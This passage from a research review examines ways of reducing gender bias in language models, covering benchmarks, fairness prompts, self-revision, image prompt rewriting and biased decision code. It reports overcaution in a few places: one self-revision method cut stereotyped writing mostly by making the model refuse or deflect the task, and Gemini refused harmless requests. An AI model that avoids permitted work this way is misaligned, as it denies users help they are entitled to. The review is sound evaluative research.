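Most of these methods aim to make a model respond the same way whatever the person's gender, but sometimes the correct response depends on gender. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of them.

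The researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions on eight topics, including law, occupations and religion. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. Questions on four of the topics have factual answers. Answers on the other four depend on value judgments that the researchers state openly, such as whether a group deserves extra help to enter an occupation.

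Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness measures how often the model is right to draw a distinction. It is the number of correct answers in the first half, divided by that number plus the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half. If a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly names a group in 200 of 1,000 where they don't, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives one-third on both.

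Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two existing fairness measures among ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those measures, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

When Wang and colleagues added instructions to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every test of three larger models. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to draw them where they shouldn't.

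The scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how large the problem is for gender alone. The experiment also tested instructions, not edits to a model's activations or neurons. Pan and colleagues ran a small test of internal changes on Llama 3.2 3B, using one of the eight topics. Applying BiasEdit to gender lowered difference awareness from 0.24 to 0.20. Strengthening neurons raised it to 0.33, which is no better than guessing. Contextual awareness rose from 0.23 to 0.47, a more meaningful improvement.

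Erasing gender could do harm in medicine, which the questions do not cover. The model that suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male had used too little information about gender, and such errors would probably become more common if engineers removed gender from all of its activations. Restoring a male or female label wouldn't solve every case, since a trans man may still need cervical screening. The model needs the relevant facts about the patient's body, but it should ignore gender when assessing whether the patient is exaggerating pain.

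Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by limiting where a correction applies. Karvonen and Marks describe their edit as a way to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, without necessarily removing everything a model has learned about them. A hospital could use such an edit when a model ranks job applicants and switch it off when the same model reads patients' notes.

Models may have the relevant knowledge despite their low scores on difference awareness. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models default to equal treatment because they have to decide in a single step both whether groups differ and whether the difference matters. Separating these decisions significantly improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If that explanation is right, permanently erasing gender from a model would destroy knowledge that it could have used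 correctly with a better procedure.

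## Instructions, self-revision and head-to-head tests of the methods

People who can't retrain a model or edit its activations can still tell it not to discriminate, ask it to reason before answering, or have it revise its first answer. These methods work on commercial chatbots, and in two recent comparisons they generally did better than further training. However, much of the evidence comes from questions where "not enough information" is always a safe answer.

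### Asking for an unbiased answer

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). Ganguli, Askell and colleagues gave BBQ's ambiguous questions to chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. In one version, they added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. In another, they also had the model write out how it could avoid stereotyping before choosing an answer.

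Larger models were more biased without these additions, but with both, the largest model's bias score was 84% lower, averaged over nine kinds of bias. The researchers never defined bias for the models, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about it in training.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) cite a model with 3.8 billion parameters that could self-correct after safety training.

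In a separate test, the Anthropic team measured gender bias by having models fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations. Without an instruction, the correlation between a model's probability of using a female pronoun and women's share of the occupation was about 0.5. It fell to about 0 when the researchers told large models to avoid gender bias, and rose to nearly 1 when they told the models to match the workforce.

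The prompts that asked models to match the workforce gave them the percentages, such as 90% female pronouns for nurses, so this part tested whether models follow instructions rather than whether they know the statistics. A model could reach a correlation of 0 by mostly writing "their", so that score doesn't mean "he" and "she" were equally common. The researchers leave open which result is fairer.

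Instructions can also overcorrect for bias. In a test about admitting law students to a course, the largest model favored white students over Black students by 3 percentage points without an instruction. With the instruction and the reasoning step, it favored Black students by 7 points. The researchers did not run this test for gender.

### Revising a first answer

In self-revision, a model answers a question and then gets a second prompt asking it to correct its answer. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, illustrate their version with a BBQ question. A man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model has to choose who was the secretary. Suppose it answers "the woman". The second prompt repeats the question and the answer, and asks the model to work through three steps, which might produce this:

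1. Recognize: The answer assumes that the woman is more likely to be the secretary.
2. Reflect: Nothing in the question indicates either person's job, and men work as secretaries too.
3. Replace: There is not enough information to tell.

If the question had said that the woman was there as secretary to take the minutes, the first answer would have been correct and this revision would have made it wrong. A fair test of self-revision therefore needs both questions that include such information and questions that leave it out.

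Liu and colleagues used only ambiguous questions. Mistral 7B correctly answered 79% of those about gender without help. Repeating an instruction to avoid bias over five rounds raised this to 92%, and adding reasoning raised it to 99%. Comments from another model worked about as well as reasoning.

The researchers argue that the improvement is superficial. When they asked the model which group in each question was the target of a stereotype, the self-correction prompts made its answers worse for four of six kinds of bias. This may not matter to someone who only wants a fair answer, but a model that has become more likely to choose "unknown" without getting better at recognizing stereotypes may not do as well on a task without that option.

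More rounds of self-correction don't necessarily help. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance stabilizes over successive rounds as the repeated instruction makes the model less uncertain. This can help in deciding when to stop, though a model could also settle on a wrong answer.

### Adding variety to image prompts

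A developer can also have software rewrite a user's request before an image generator receives it. Suppose a generator draws a woman in 10% of its portraits of surgeons. If the software adds the word "female" to a share f of the requests, women will appear in

f + 0.1(1 − f)

of the pictures. Adding it to 44% of requests brings women's share to about half, without any retraining. But if the software treats "a US senator in 1800" the same way, at least 44% of the pictures will show women, although every senator then was a man.

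Google's Gemini made errors of this kind. In February 2024, Google stopped it from generating images of people after users shared its pictures of a female pope and of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also come to refuse some harmless requests. His explanation does not establish whether prompt rewriting, training or both caused the errors.

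In August 2024, Google began letting users generate images of people again with a newer generator, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers. Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people and all images of children. Those limits address other kinds of misuse and don't show whether Imagen 3 depicts surgeons or senators more accurately.

### Four prompting methods against four training methods

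*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and also tested the four prompting methods on GPT-4o mini. Those four were warning the model about bias, telling it to reason about how to avoid bias, having it revise its own answer, and having it rewrite the question before answering it in a new session.

Two of the training methods were direct preference optimization and fine-tuning on replies that contradict stereotypes. A third, Safe RLHF, rewards helpfulness and penalizes harm. The fourth, the task vector method, trains a deliberately biased copy of the model and subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original.

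One task used 15,678 ambiguous BBQ questions, of which 2,828 were about gender. The other used the final reply in five-turn conversations from FairMT-Bench. The score is the percentage of replies that were not stereotyped. On BBQ, answering "unknown" scores the same as contradicting the stereotype.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: BBQ | Llama 3.1 8B: conversations | Qwen2.5 7B: BBQ | Qwen2.5 7B: conversations |
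|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52% | 77% | 44% | 59% |
| Warning | 53% | 89% | 47% | 94% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 94% | 87% | 95% |
| Self-revision | 83% | 83% | 58% | 84% |
| Rewriting the question | 96% | 79% | 81% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 82% | 44% | 66% |
| Preference optimization | 59% | 83% | 43% | 60% |
| Safe RLHF | 46% | 89% | 39% | 44% |
| Task vector | 83% | 81% | 65% | 64% |

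On average, prompting beat training on both tasks in all six models where the researchers compared the two approaches. Rewriting the question worked well on short BBQ questions but much less so in long conversations, where it sometimes changed the meaning. It also used almost six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the warning. The task vector did well on BBQ with Llama, but it cut the model's accuracy on a two-choice test of cause and effect from 94% to 60%, not far above guessing.

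The reasoning prompt also told the model to avoid bias, and reasoning alone does not explain its success. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Qwen3, were built to reason before answering, yet they scored only 47% and 50% on BBQ without the prompt, compared with 96% and 92% with it. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which just asking GPT-3 models to think step by step made their answers more stereotyped.

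In the published breakdown for GPT-4o mini, the reasoning prompt raised the share of questions the model answered with "unknown" from 20% to 88%. Of its other answers, 66% were stereotyped without the prompt and 65% with it. The prompt made the model much less likely to guess, but when it did guess, it was almost as likely to follow the stereotype as before.

Xu and colleagues left out BBQ's clear questions, where the text gives the answer, so their results can't show whether the prompts also made models choose "unknown" on those questions. In the neuron experiments by Lin and colleagues described earlier, prompting methods lowered accuracy on such questions in most cases.

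The comparison also put the training methods at a disadvantage. Models were trained on short descriptions, such as a reply describing a physicist as a young woman, and then tested on multiple-choice questions. The prompting methods used instructions written for the test, and on BBQ these could name the kind of bias to avoid. The results show that this training transferred poorly to the tests, but not that training in general works less well than prompting.

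### Self-revision against eleven other methods

Raj and colleagues took five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype or taking the stereotyped person's perspective. They turned each technique into a three-step procedure and taught it to models in three ways: by putting it in the prompt, by training them on 500 machine-written examples, and by using it to guide self-revision. They compared these with eleven existing methods on five bias tests.

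Methods using self-revision, alone or after training, took the top two places in the average ranking for all three models. The researchers designed the top-ranked method and ran the other methods themselves, so a comparison by an independent team would be more convincing.

Two of the five tests, WinoBias and WinoGender, are specifically about gender, and lower figures are better on both. In the table, the WinoBias figure is the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, in percentage points. The WinoGender figure is the percentage of paired sentences on which the model's answers disagree.

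| Model and test | No correction | Training alone | Revision alone | Training and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WinoBias | 27.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WinoGender | 19.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, WinoBias | 7.7 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, WinoGender | 6.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WinoBias | 14.4 | 15.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WinoGender | 7.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

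Revision alone clearly narrowed the WinoBias gap for all three models, but its improvement on WinoGender was statistically clear only for Qwen. Training alone had no clear effect on either gender test for any model.

The average ranking also hides some tests on which other methods beat self-revision. On Llama 3.1 8B, an older method called DebiasNLG had a WinoBias gap of 2 points and a WinoGender figure of 7.1%, both lower than self-revision's. It ranked poorly because it skewed the model's results on other tests. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, the corrected model preferred the stereotyped sentence only 9% of the time, far below the neutral 50%.

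Self-revision had drawbacks too. It doubled the running time because the model has to answer twice. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions but increased it on the clear ones. The main results give bias scores for BBQ but not accuracy, so this comparison also doesn't show how often revision replaces a correct answer with "unknown".

The results for open-ended writing are less encouraging. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B finish sentences such as "The woman was thought of as", and an automatic classifier judged whether each ending was positive or negative. Self-revision had no detectable effect on the share of negative endings across all groups, but in the sentences about gender that share rose from 1.7% to 8.3% for women and from 3.3% to 11.1% for men, averaged over two sets of prompts. The share of positive endings about men's work also rose, from 7% to 58%, so revision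 seems to have replaced many neutral descriptions with both positive and negative opinions.

In another writing test, with 50 prompts, training plus revision nearly eliminated stereotyped content, but the model's score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 2. This method ranked first for that model in the main comparison, and here it reduced harm largely by making the model avoid the task. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their procedures change how a model processes social information or only improve its output scores.

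### Bias in code that makes decisions

A firm may also ask a language model to write a program that makes decisions about people. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions to judge credit risk, predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For each setting, they collected 100 functions and ran them on real records, changing only each person's recorded sex. They called a function biased if more than 10% of the results changed.

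The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's functions that were biased by sex. Gemini's figures without correction were similar, at 32%, 84% and 69%.

| Method | Credit risk | High income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21% | 78% | 74% |
| Examples of unbiased code | 15% | 41% | 42% |
| Reasoning about which fields to use | 10% | 5% | 21% |
| Examples with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
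| Automated review and rewriting | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Naming sex as a protected attribute | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The text of the paper gives 11% instead of 21% for reasoning on the reoffending data.)

Just telling GPT-4o that sex was a protected attribute worked as well as the most elaborate prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the model then tended to leave sex out of the function. Letting it search the web helped much less, and 73% of the income functions were still biased.

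These zeros show that the functions rarely or never relied on the recorded sex, but they could still use proxies. The income data includes a field that identifies some people as "husband" or "wife". A function could ignore sex, give extra points to husbands and pass the test, because the researchers left that field unchanged when they switched a person's sex. Under the 10% threshold, a function could also change the result for 9% of people and still count as unbiased. The researchers chose the threshold themselves and say no theory supplies a definitive one.

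The study measured the functions' bias but not their accuracy, so it doesn't show how the corrections affected accuracy. One advantage of code over asking a chatbot about each applicant is that a prompt needs to work only once, and the firm can then inspect the function and check its selection rates on real records before using it.

### How far the results carry

Training a model to reduce one kind of bias can also reduce others. In *BiasFreeBench*, preference optimization worked about as well with examples about gender alone as with examples covering several kinds of bias. Raj and colleagues also found that procedures taught with gender examples reduced other biases by up to 14.8%. These results suggest that the models learned something more general than facts about women and men. But the tests had similar formats for every kind of bias, so the models may partly have learned a way of answering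 that carried over from one test to another.

It is harder to know whether the results apply to current models, because none of these studies tested the strongest systems of December 2026. In *BiasFreeBench*, prompting worked better on larger Qwen2.5 models, while the effect of training stayed about the same. The prompting result is consistent with the Anthropic results from 2023. Current models will therefore probably follow a fairness instruction at least as well as the models in these studies. They may also have less room to improve on BBQ's ambiguous questions, since even GPT-4 answered nearly all of them correctly.

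System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, provide little evidence on this. A BBQ score, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, doesn't measure how much a user's instruction could change the model's behavior or how the model would treat applicants with women's and men's names.

The biggest uncertainty is whether these methods work in real use. A recruiter usually needs a choice or a score, so a model can't avoid bias by answering "unknown", as it can on BBQ. Fairness instructions were unreliable in the hiring experiments by Gerszberg and colleagues. Good results on BBQ are weak evidence that a fairness prompt will work for an employer's decisions, so an employer should test the prompt on its own kind of decision before relying on it.

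### When the user wants a biased answer

Instructions and self-revision depend on whoever writes the prompts. An employer who wants to hire fewer women can leave out the fairness instruction or reverse it. The large models in the 2023 pronoun test could follow instructions to ignore the workforce statistics or to match them. Xu and colleagues warn that people could use the tested methods to make models more biased.

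A harmful instruction can also look neutral, such as a requirement to use every available field, which a firm could describe as being thorough. When the researchers gave GPT-4o this requirement for its credit-risk functions, 62% of the functions were biased by sex, compared with 21% when it could choose the fields.

A company that runs a model for other people has more control over how they use it. It can add an instruction to every conversation or have a second model check each reply, and the user can't simply delete these steps. *BiasFreeBench* offers some support for adding instructions. The reasoning prompt raised every model's score to at least 94% across all of FairMT-Bench, which includes 864 conversations designed to get around a model's safeguards. But the users in these conversations had no chance to argue with the instruction afterward, and the scores don't show how well it worked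 on those 864 alone.

Training and activation edits stay in place whatever a user types, so in principle they are better protection against a hostile user. In the same conversations, though, the training methods performed worse on average than the prompts. They also offer little protection once someone has downloaded the model, as with filtered image models.

None of these methods would stop the employer from using a discriminatory rule that doesn't mention gender, such as rejecting everyone with a career gap. A model could apply that rule accurately without writing a stereotyped sentence.
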